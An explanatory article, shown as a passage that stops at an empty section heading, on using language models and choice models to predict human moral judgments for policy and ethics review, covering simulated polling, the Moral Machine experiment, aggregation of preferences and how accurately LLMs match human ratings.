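# Using AI models of human moral judgment as proxies in ethics review and policy design

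## What does it mean to use a model of moral judgment as a proxy?

A moral-judgment model is a statistical or AI model that predicts how people will judge an action or choose between options when the question is moral. The prediction is a proxy if someone uses it instead of those people's own judgments, or before getting them. Such models used to be specialist tools. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer text, have made them available to anyone who can type a question. Companies now sell "polls" in which LLMs supply all the answers, and ethicists have proposed LLMs as aids to the committees that review research on people.

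Suppose a health department has drafted a triage policy, a rule for whom doctors treat first when there is not enough treatment for everyone. The draft gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive and breaks ties by age. The department wants to know how the public would judge the policy. It can pay 1,000 people to answer a survey, or it can put the same questions to an LLM and have the answers that afternoon.

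The survey has a real precedent in *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020), which put 38 dilemmas to 763 UK adults in the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each dilemma had one ventilator and two patients who differed in only one respect: chance of survival, life expectancy, age, expected length of treatment, disability or frailty. Respondents picked a patient or chose to toss a coin. Large majorities picked the patient with the better chance of survival when the gap was wide, but about half chose the coin when the chances were 51% and 49%. If a university runs a survey like this as research, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) must approve it first. The committee might ask whether questions about dying patients could distress the respondents, some of whom will have lost relatives.

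The simplest way to use an LLM as a proxy is persona prompting. The department describes a person to the model, such as a 44-year-old woman in Leeds who left school at 18, and asks it to answer as her. Each description produces one simulated respondent, and these respondents are also called silicon samples. Commercial versions add more detail. The company Aaru, for example, also gives each simulated person the news that such a person would probably see, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer copy, the digital twin, which researchers build from one real person's past survey answers and interviews. The department could also ask the LLM directly what share of UK adults would pick each answer. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026)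 reports that these direct estimates recover the spread of human answers better than asking the model the same question repeatedly.

Choice models, an older kind of model of moral judgment, give a weight to each feature of an option, such as survival or youth. They add up the weights and predict that a person will choose the option with the higher total. Researchers must first collect people's choices to set the weights. An LLM will answer without such data from the population in question, which makes it cheap to use but also means its answer needs checking.

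### Whose judgment the model stands in for

"How would people judge this policy?" is at least three questions, depending on the people.

If the department means the general public, the target is a set of percentages for the whole adult population, and a good survey is the natural check.

The model may be meant to stand in for the people a policy would affect most, such as frail older people, disabled people and their families. In the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, 74% of respondents gave the ventilator to a non-disabled patient over one with a profound learning disability. A model could predict that figure exactly without showing a department how people with learning disabilities, or their parents, would receive a policy based on it. Suppose that 2 adults in every 100 belong to the group a rule puts at a disadvantage, and that the model mispredicts the judgment of every one of them.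 Its figure for the whole public is then off by at most two percentage points, which is within the margin of error (about three points) of a survey of 1,000 people. A busy department would check the model by comparing its average with the survey's, and that comparison could not reveal the failure.

Sometimes the affected person is one patient. A patient preference predictor is an algorithm that uses data on similar patients to estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* recounts the main objection to it, that treatment should follow the patient's own values and not correlations with race, age or income. A predictor that is right about most patients of a certain age may still be wrong about a particular one. In response to the objection, other researchers proposed an LLM trained further on the patient's own digital traces.

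Or the department may want to know what an expert committee would decide. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, in *Chat-IRB?*, propose LLMs trained further on the literature and records of IRBs, with access to up-to-date documents. A committee's judgment is a different sort of thing from a survey answer. Its members apply rules to a long document and have to give reasons, so the yardstick would be past decisions and the quality of the reasons. (The yardstick itself wobbles, since inconsistency between committees is one of the problems that the proposal sets out to fix.)

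The public, patients and health professionals sometimes disagree about organ allocation. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) reviews an Australian study in which the general public mostly ranked fairness principles highest, such as priority for the sickest or for those who had waited longest, while health professionals favoured getting the most benefit from each organ. But in another study, German patients and their representatives leaned towards life expectancy and quality of life, and Bunnik calls the evidence overall inconclusive. So even if a model predicts the public's judgments well, the department cannot apply a standard correction to get those of patients or doctors. It has to test the model against each group whose judgment it wants to predict.

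### Four uses, from least to most reliance

The least demanding use is improving the wording of a question or proposal. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, built a tool that runs a draft survey past 50 simulated participants and reads the reasoning the LLM writes before each answer. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past 30 days. When simulating people who knew little about AI, the LLM wrote that they would be bad at spotting it and answered "rarely"; for people who knew AI well, it answered "often". The question had mixed up how much AI content people met with how much they could recognise. The simulated answers need not be accurate to reveal this kind of flaw, because a question open to incompatible readings is badly worded even if an LLM produced those readings. Dillion and colleagues add that LLMs can predict fairly well which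 moral scenarios will confuse human readers, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. The health department could find out in this way, before its survey goes out, that "priority for patients with more years ahead of them" sounds to some readers like a rule about illness and to others like a rule about age.

At the next level, the LLM flags problems for people to examine. It reads a draft policy, or a researcher's application to an ethics committee, and lists what people are likely to object to. Examples include pre-review screening and consistency checks, two of the jobs that Porsdam Mann and colleagues have in mind. Uri Gal, a business-school professor, suggests another in The Canberra Times, which is for policymakers to use ChatGPT as a devil's advocate. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the reader's time. A missed problem does no harm if people still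 read as carefully as they did before, but that is a large assumption if they adopted the tool to save time.

In the third use, advising, the decision-maker receives the prediction as evidence, for example that 70% of people would accept version B of the policy and 55% would accept version A. Political campaigns already work this way. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican consultants who poll Aaru's simulated voters and test advertisements on them. The model's errors can affect the decision in this use, and some kinds of advice are safer than others. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, discusses a 2026 study in *Nature* in which GPT-4 was often good at ranking messages by their effect on people but estimated the effects at about twice their real size. A minister could use such a model to choose between two leaflets and still be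 badly misled about whether either would have enough effect to be worth printing. The minister also can't rely on the model to warn of such errors, since Dillion and colleagues found that LLMs are poor at estimating their own error on moral questions.

The most demanding use of a proxy is to replace human input entirely, which leaves no human answers that could show the proxy is wrong. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 78.8% of Americans support more federal funding to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, and that 79.2% support paid maternity leave from employers. The word "respondents" appears throughout, but according to a note at the end, Aaru produced the results by simulating thousands of individuals. Axios covered the findings as it would any other poll and later corrected the story.

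Researchers can also replace only some human answers with model predictions. They collect a set of real human answers, called a calibration sample, and use it to measure and correct the errors in a much larger set of predictions. Hullman and colleagues prefer this to assuming that human and model answers are interchangeable, though the correction rests on assumptions that researchers must justify each time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that matching human averages, using a stronger model, or even calibrating successfully does not by itself show that a study can use fewer people.

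Advocates mostly propose starting at the low end of this scale. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that simulations were ready for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. They left complete studies for later, including tests of large government policies that nobody could run on real people.

### Predicting a judgment is not making one

"What share of adults would call this policy fair?" and "Is this policy fair?" look alike, and an LLM will answer both fluently, but researchers can use a survey to check only the first answer.

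Studies consistently find that the public wants to give lower priority for organs to patients whose own behaviour, such as drinking, helped to cause their illness. Bunnik argues that policymakers should not follow the public here, because addiction is an illness largely beyond the patient's control and because the exclusion conflicts with the equal moral worth of patients. Even a model that predicted the public's preference without error would not show whether she is right, because that depends on questions about responsibility and equality. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly say of their own survey of real people that the public's views bear on whether a triage policy is democratically legitimate but do not settle which policy to adopt.

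It is easy to confuse predicting people's moral judgments with reasoning well about policy. Gal's article starts from the finding that ChatGPT's ratings of moral scenarios closely matched human ratings, and concludes that ChatGPT could help governments reason about immigration or drug policy. Perhaps it could, but the match is weak evidence about the quality of its arguments on drug policy. It shows that the model can predict ratings.

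### Forecasting an answer is not measuring an opinion

The other distinction comes from the debate over simulated polling. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts a number that does not exist yet, such as the count of ballots for a candidate. A measurement must be tied to something quantifiable that exists now, such as what voters currently think. Nobody needs to talk to voters to forecast an election. Recht finds silicon sampling baffling but readily grants that LLMs are excellent at prediction. He says the academic disputes are all about measurement.

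Even Synthetic Users, which sells the method, calls a simulated electorate a model of a population, "not a measurement of one", in *Why Simulate an Electorate*. It recommends stating each prediction before the event and then comparing it with the outcome. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* could do this with the results of 14 races. The synthetic data did worse than polling averages, though Verasight sells surveys and has an interest in the answer. A triage policy has no election result to check against, but the department can treat the LLM's output as a forecast of a particular survey, then run that survey, at least on a small sample, and compare the two.

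A large number of simulated respondents can hide the difference. In a survey of *n* people drawn at random, the expected squared error of a percentage is roughly

bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the share who say yes and the bias is whatever error remains however many people answer. With 1,000 people the second term gives a margin of about three points either way. With 50,000 simulated respondents it shrinks to less than half a point, but the bias stays, and the bias is now the gap between the LLM and the public. The result is a very precise estimate of what the model would output. The poll-tracking site 50+1 (2026) gives this as one reason for keeping simulated polls out of its averages: extra simulated respondents contain no new information about what the public thinks.

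Real polls also rely partly on modeling. In *Unreal Is Here* (2026), a post carried by Theory of Computing Report, Recht argues that simulation appeals to pollsters because they already use statistical models to compensate for people who refuse to answer. That is a fair point, and it means the department's survey deserves some suspicion too. But those models adjust answers that real people gave. Nate Silver, commenting in Silver Bulletin, points out that without such answers, nobody will notice if opinion shifts within a small group. Suppose a hospital refuses a ventilator to a disabled teenager and the story leads the news for a week. A survey the week after would register the change in opinion. An LLM could only produce a guess at it, and only if someone had included the news in its input.

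### The case for proxies, and the worries

Advocates begin with speed and cost. Synthetic Users says it can do in minutes a job that takes a polling firm two weeks and a five-figure budget, and Silver Bulletin, which is critical of the method, does not dispute that it is faster and cheaper. The better argument, at least for policy, is that an LLM can test more variants. Wilkinson and colleagues changed one feature of the patients at a time, and they acknowledge that their results cannot show how much each feature weighs against the others or how the features interact. With six features at three levels each, there are 729 possible patients and 265,356 possible pairs. Survey designers ask about a well-chosen subset, but an LLM could go through far more of the pairs, and ten drafts of the policy as well, before the department surveys anyone. The department could then spend its survey budget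 on the two or three drafts that look defensible. Some researchers also hope to use LLMs to learn about groups that surveys seldom reach, though the simulated answers are hardest to check for those groups. Gallup is testing the method by comparing simulated answers with those of its human panel, and calls the early results close enough to continue.

This use of models also raises several worries. LLMs reproduce human moral judgments well only where people largely agree, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026), and departments seldom seek public views on such questions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that digital twins are especially error-prone for some groups, including Black adults and Republicans. Readers may mistake a simulated result for real public opinion, as happened with the maternal health "poll". Bickley warns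 that the company behind a model can change or withdraw it without notice, after which nobody can repeat the analysis behind a policy. Prediction is also no substitute for consultation, in which a public body asks people for their views before it decides and has a duty to consider the answers. Simulated respondents have no stake in the policy and cannot hold the department to that duty.

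## What did the Moral Machine show about turning public choices into policy?

In June 2016, a team at the MIT Media Lab opened the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whichever way it goes. Years before anyone sold simulated polls, researchers collected choices from millions of real people through the site and built a model to choose on their behalf. With that many answers, random sampling error is tiny, so the remaining difficulties come from who took part, what the website let them say, and how researchers combined the answers.

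### Forty million choices

In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car can carry on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and each session has thirteen dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by the end of 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million of these decisions.

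The dilemmas varied in nine ways. Six concerned the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. These factors combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover, so software generated them at random.

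The randomness also keeps the analysis simple. To find the effect of age, the researchers took the share of cases in which users spared the young characters and subtracted the share in which they spared the old ones. Everything else about the dilemmas varies at random and averages out. The result, known as the average marginal component effect (AMCE), was 0.49 for age. Since a dilemma of young against old always ends with one side alive, users must have spared the young about three times in four. (The figure mixes up how many people favour the young with how firmly they do so. It would be the same if everyone spared the young three times in four, or if half the users always did and the other half ignored age.)

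Moral Machine users most strongly preferred saving humans over pets and saving more lives. They also tended to favour characters who were crossing legally, had high status, were fit or were women. They cared least about whether the car had to swerve and whether the victims were inside it.

Awad and colleagues then computed the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results. This produced three clusters: a Western one containing North America and much of Europe; an Eastern one that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia; and a Southern one made up of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Users in countries with more economic inequality also favoured high-status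 characters more strongly. A worldwide average of these preferences may therefore not match those of any one country.

The users were self-selected. Most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on gender, age, income and education, and the effects kept their direction and order, except for the very small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who chose to take part and demographically similar people who didn't. The researchers warned policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

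### The German rule, and what the researchers claimed

More than a year before the Moral Machine results appeared, a German government-appointed commission of legal scholars, scientists, and industry and church representatives published the *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* report (2017). According to iMOVE Australia's summary, the commission's rules prohibit "any distinction between individuals based on personal features" in unavoidable accidents, and list age, gender and physical or mental constitution as examples. Bird & Bird reports in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* that the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the rules.

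Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German commission's rules. Both put human life ahead of animals. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more, but Moral Machine users clearly favoured this. The rules and the users' preferences directly conflict on age.

The researchers called the three strongest preferences possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers should consider. They did not say that Germany should change its rule, and they wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. They argued that public acceptance matters because people who dislike the rules will not buy the cars, and a government that gives children no priority must explain why and face the "strong backlash" when a car kills a child.

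The Moral Machine did not test that predicted backlash. Users said which outcome they preferred, not how they would react to a news story or what they would buy. Some evidence points the other way. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) describes experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, including when the programming spared the group they favoured.

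### Did people want the car to discriminate?

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group the car should kill, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, so the different sample does not explain the result.

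In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made the third look more attractive. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had reworded the third option so that the car still decides whom to kill but disregards personal features, and support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

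The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after their thirteen dilemmas, adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age. These users' earlier choices had favoured high-status characters, and Awad and colleagues accept that the difference reveals a bias people would not want a car to act on. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier forced choices, which may have anchored the answer.

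Because "treat equally" does not tell a car what to do, Paulo and colleagues tried a third wording that offered concrete rules for ignoring who the victims are: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate. Their sample had only 102 people, but together with the two earlier studies, their results suggest that preferences about age and gender follow different patterns.

| Third option offered | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
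|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A concrete rule (stay on course, random, alternate) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Bigman and Gray are clearly right about gender. On age, the share of people who would reject the German rule ranges from under a quarter to nearly three-fifths depending on the wording, and a larger sample would not settle which figure is right. Across all the dilemmas, acceptance of the concrete rules was 76% for staying on course, 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating. Germany's ban specifies only what a carmaker must ignore, so someone still has to choose one of these rules.

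A model trained only on people's choices between A and B may predict those choices perfectly without showing that most of those people wanted C.

### From choices to a decision procedure

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using the data to guide a car's decisions as well as to inform debate. Three of these researchers also ran the Moral Machine experiment. They reasoned that a car could act on an aggregate of people's opinions even though philosophers have argued over moral principles for centuries without agreeing. Their four-step procedure is meant only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not dictate an answer.

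1. Collect choices. They used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine users, about 14 each.
2. Fit a choice model to each voter. The model describes an outcome by 23 features, mostly counts of character types such as girls, elderly men or dogs, and gives each feature a weight.
3. Average the weights across all voters, which produces one summary model. This happens in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
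4. When a new dilemma comes up, score each option with the average weights and take the option with the highest score.

The second step allows for some inconsistency. If *β* is a voter's list of weights, and *x* and *z* are the features of two options, then

P(voter picks *x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the gap between the two scores, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 3 gives almost 100%. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

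To check the third step, Noothigattu and colleagues ran 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the summary model's pick with the winner of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Despite this high agreement, the summary model could still be wrong about what people would choose if the individual models are wrong about them. In a simulation with invented voters whose true weights were known, the method made the right collective choice 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter. The real users had supplied fewer than half that many each.

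Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out over a million voters. Random mistakes would, but a mistake that most users share, such as one caused by the missing third option, survives any amount of averaging. They also point to a smaller application in which the voters were better placed to judge. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to compare possible destinations for donated food. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. (Another team built a related model around then to break ties between kidney patients.)

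### The same voters, two different winners

Averaging people's weights can give a different result from counting their votes. For example, voters might choose between option A, which saves one young person, and option B, which saves two older people. Each voter gives some weight to youth and some to each life saved.

| | Weight on youth | Weight on each life | Score of A | Score of B | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
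| 60% of voters | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | A |
| 40% of voters | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| Averaged weights | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0 | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 | B |

In a vote, A wins by 60 to 40. Averaging the weights gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 for youth and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 for each life, so B wins. The results differ because averaging takes into account how strongly people prefer each option, and the minority prefers B by three points while the majority prefers A by only one.

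In this kind of model, people get large weights by answering consistently. Someone who applies "save the most people" without exception gets large weights, while someone who finds the cases hard and wavers gets small ones, however much they care. Perhaps strong preferences should count for more than mild ones, as many people think, but this procedure instead gives more power to people with simple rules. It would be odd for a government to adopt it without discussing that effect.

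Noothigattu and colleagues prove that practically every standard voting rule picks the same winner from the summary model. They therefore don't have to choose between voting rules, but this does not help here, because the averaging has already happened. Under their formula, the 60% would pick A about 84% of the time and the 40% almost never would, so A would win the vote with 50.5%. The summary model would still pick B. This example would be among the 1.8% of cases that were mismatches, and nothing guarantees that mismatches are rare on the questions that decide a policy.

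### What averaging does to minorities

In the example the minority got its way. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that over many cases a minority will usually get less than its share. They imagine two groups whose members all agree among themselves, and treat each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. They give all arrows the same length, so that nobody gains influence by being consistent. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, then

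minority's share of disputes won = (angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups)

The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. A minority of 20% would win about 16% of disputes if the arrows are at right angles, but about 6% if they are at 150 degrees, where the groups disagree about most things. In the example of A and B, the minority of 40% would win about 47% of disputes with the weights in the table, but 39% if everyone's weights had the same length. A technical decision about scaling, which few members of the public would hear of, therefore determines whether the minority gets more or less than its share.

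The minority fares even worse if people answer strategically, because the majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's pull on the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to exaggerate, but people would have a reason if a transport ministry announced that their answers would set the rules for self-driving cars.

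In defence of averaging, a plain majority vote is harsher on the minority. With two solid blocs, the larger one wins every vote even when everyone is honest. Taking the median weight for each feature has the same effect, though it removes the individual's incentive to exaggerate. The only simple method Feffer and colleagues find that is both proportional and safe from manipulation is to draw one person at random and use that person's weights for everyone. Few governments would choose crash rules by lottery, and Feffer and colleagues do not recommend it. They suggest that people with conflicting values need ways to debate and reconcile them, and that no formula for combining their answers can do this.

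Somebody also has to choose the features before any averaging starts. The Moral Machine included gender and social status but left out race. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that omitting race is itself an ethical choice, and one that the survey data cannot justify. Bigman and Gray make the point from the other side: if the website had asked users to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. The designers evidently decided that some public preferences should not count, and they did so without consulting the public. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to a related shortcut, in which engineers score an algorithm by how closely it matches the survey and so let survey data stand in for moral facts. (Whether a majority's preference has any moral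 authority is a separate question.)

### Are crashes like these the right cases?

Drivers almost never have to choose whom to kill, so policy for self-driving cars will mostly concern decisions every driver makes, such as how much room to give a cyclist or how fast to pass a school. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, since drivers who die in one cannot report it and survivors may not have noticed that they had a choice. They add that society should agree in advance on what the cars will do, however rare the dilemmas are.

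This answers the complaint about frequency, but a harder problem is that the car in the Moral Machine knows exactly who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. A real car can only estimate both, and its choices shift small risks between people. Someone who would save one child over two pensioners when the deaths are certain might not want cars to routinely pass slightly closer to pensioners to give children more room. A road regulator would have to decide how to distribute these small risks, and the experiment has no data on what people think about that.

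### When LLMs face the same dilemmas

Researchers have since put the dilemmas to LLMs, which need no fitted weights. In the largest of these studies, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto described thousands of crashes in words to 52 models from 2023 and 2024 and told each model to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". They computed the same nine effects as for the human users and measured the distance between the two sets as the square root of the summed squared differences.

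GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, with a distance of 0.6, or a typical difference of 0.2 on each of the nine effects. The median was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for open models. A program that chose by coin toss would have nine effects of zero and would score between 1.1 and 1.2 against the human values that the study reports, so about half of the open models were no closer to the human answers than a coin toss. Open models above 10 billion parameters did better, with a median of 0.9.

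Even the closest models tended to exaggerate. Human users spared people over pets about 80% of the time, and GPT-4 did so more than 95% of the time. Users slightly favoured women, at roughly 55%, where GPT-4 reached 70%. A policymaker who read GPT-4's choices as a poll would learn which side most people were on and would badly underestimate the number who disagreed. Some models reversed a human preference. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, favoured characters of lower social status. (The German rule would forbid that as well.)

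Newer versions were not reliably closer to the human answers. The distance for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1, and GPT-4o was further from the human answers than GPT-4. Today's models are much more capable than any of these, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming they are better proxies without checking.

A more basic doubt is whether the LLMs were responding to the dilemmas at all. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study by Takemoto that used the same method on four models. They found that the software had not balanced the order of the options. The larger group, for example, appeared on the same side about three times in four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore falsely appear to have moral preferences.

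Oh and Demberg then balanced the data and asked four open models the same questions in 16 formats, changing only details such as the labels, the order of the options or the punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.61% of the dilemmas. The other three did so for 1.28% or less. Swapping the order of the two outcomes changed Mistral 7B's choice in 78% of cases, which means it was mostly picking a label. In contrast, Awad and colleagues found the same effects in human users whichever side of the screen an outcome appeared on.

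Some of the inconsistency is chance, because the researchers used settings that make a model's answers partly random. But chance cannot explain much of it in the 70-billion-parameter model, which changed only 11% of its answers when they altered a separator but 37% when they swapped the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". A failure to understand the task does not explain the inconsistency either, because the models did well when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

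The 70-billion-parameter model was also much more consistent on some features than on others. In dilemmas where the options differed in a single respect, changing the question's format changed the model's answer 16% of the time for humans against pets, 22% for more lives against fewer, 59% for age and 70% for gender. A health department drafting a triage policy might well ask about age, where the model's answer depended mainly on the question's format.

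These results weaken the comparison across 52 models, because bin Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier study's method and reused its results for four models, including GPT-4. Oh and Demberg found that, with balanced data, the larger models, including GPT-4, still had preferences, but many of these differed substantially from those first reported. They did not test GPT-4 on the 16 formats, so it is unknown how steady its judgments, the closest match to human ones, would be across them.

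## How accurately do language models predict average moral judgments?

The debate over using LLMs in place of human raters began with one number. In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, compared GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, with human raters on 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Across them, the model's ratings and the average human ratings had a correlation of 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.)

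Each prompt contained an instruction, four example scenarios with ratings, and a new scenario to rate, according to the post *How are those AI participants doing anyway*. The researchers drew the examples at random from 16 that they had set aside. Kurt Gray, a psychologist and one of the researchers, says in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that he had at first assumed experiments would be off limits for LLMs. After seeing the result, he wondered whether anyone still needed to ask people such questions.

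One reason to doubt the result was that the scenarios came from earlier studies, so GPT-3.5's training data might have included them or discussions of them.

### The 2026 test

In a later paper, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Gray and other colleagues took 72 of the old scenarios and wrote a new version of each, changing how much help or harm resulted, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the person acted on purpose. A sample of 727 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, rated the 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four LLMs rated the same scenarios.

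| Model | Correlation, old scenarios | Correlation, new scenarios | Typical error, old | Typical error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in points on the rating scale. Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The models did a little worse on the new scenarios, but the difference in absolute error was 0.08 points and not statistically significant. Memorized text therefore can't explain most of the agreement.

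The researchers asked the models how ethical each action was, not what Americans would say, and compared the models' answers with the average human judgment. The close match shows that the models' own judgments were similar to the average human ones. A model could in principle match the average more closely if the prompt asked for a prediction.

Qwen's typical error over all the scenarios was 0.75 points. For comparison, Dillion and colleagues split the human raters into two random halves 1,000 times, and the averages of the two halves differed by 0.23 points per scenario. All four models were further from the human averages than sampling noise would explain, though the researchers rightly add that a detectable gap does not necessarily matter in practice.

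The models can also be compared with a very small survey. Individual Americans' ratings of a single scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, so the average of *n* randomly chosen people will typically miss the true average by 1.35/√*n*, which is 0.95 points for two people and 0.78 for three. Qwen estimated the average about as well as a survey of three random Americans would, and GPT-5 about as well as a survey of two. This comparison is harsh, because part of the models' error is a consistent exaggeration that a modest set of human answers could correct, but it is useful context for the correlation.

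### Why a correlation of 0.97 can mislead

On the old scenarios, GPT-3.5 and Qwen have the same correlation of 0.97, although GPT-3.5's mean squared error is almost three times as large. Correlation is unaffected by stretching the scale, so a model that doubled every human rating would have a correlation of 1 despite being badly wrong about nearly all of them.

Correlation also depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers choose. If a model's errors are unrelated to the human averages, then

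r = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the human averages across scenarios and *e* is the typical size of the model's error. With illustrative numbers:

| Scenarios | Spread of human averages (*s*) | Model's error (*e*) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good and clearly bad acts | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Contested questions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows. It looks much better in the first row because the scenarios' ratings are so far apart that an error of 0.6 points hardly affects their order.

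The scenarios in the 2023 study seem to have been mostly of the first kind. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new human ratings for 30 of them and published the averages. Sixteen of the averages are +2.4 or higher, fourteen are −1.96 or lower, and none fall in between. A rule that gave +1 to every good act and −1 to every bad one would correlate with these averages at 0.99. The four LLMs they tested had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. A near-perfect correlation on this set therefore shows little more than that a model can tell helping a neighbour paint a house from shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage.

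Policy questions are usually of the second kind. By the time a health department consults anyone about allocating ventilators, it has rejected the drafts that nearly everyone would hate, such as giving them to the highest bidder, and wants to compare the two or three that are left. Suppose the public's average ratings of two drafts differ by 0.3 points, and the model's error on each is 0.6 points. If the errors are independent, the model will put the drafts in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its errors on two similar drafts are probably related and would partly cancel, so the true figure may be higher, but the correlation on scenarios about kittens and babies doesn't show by how much.

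### Family values in 32 countries

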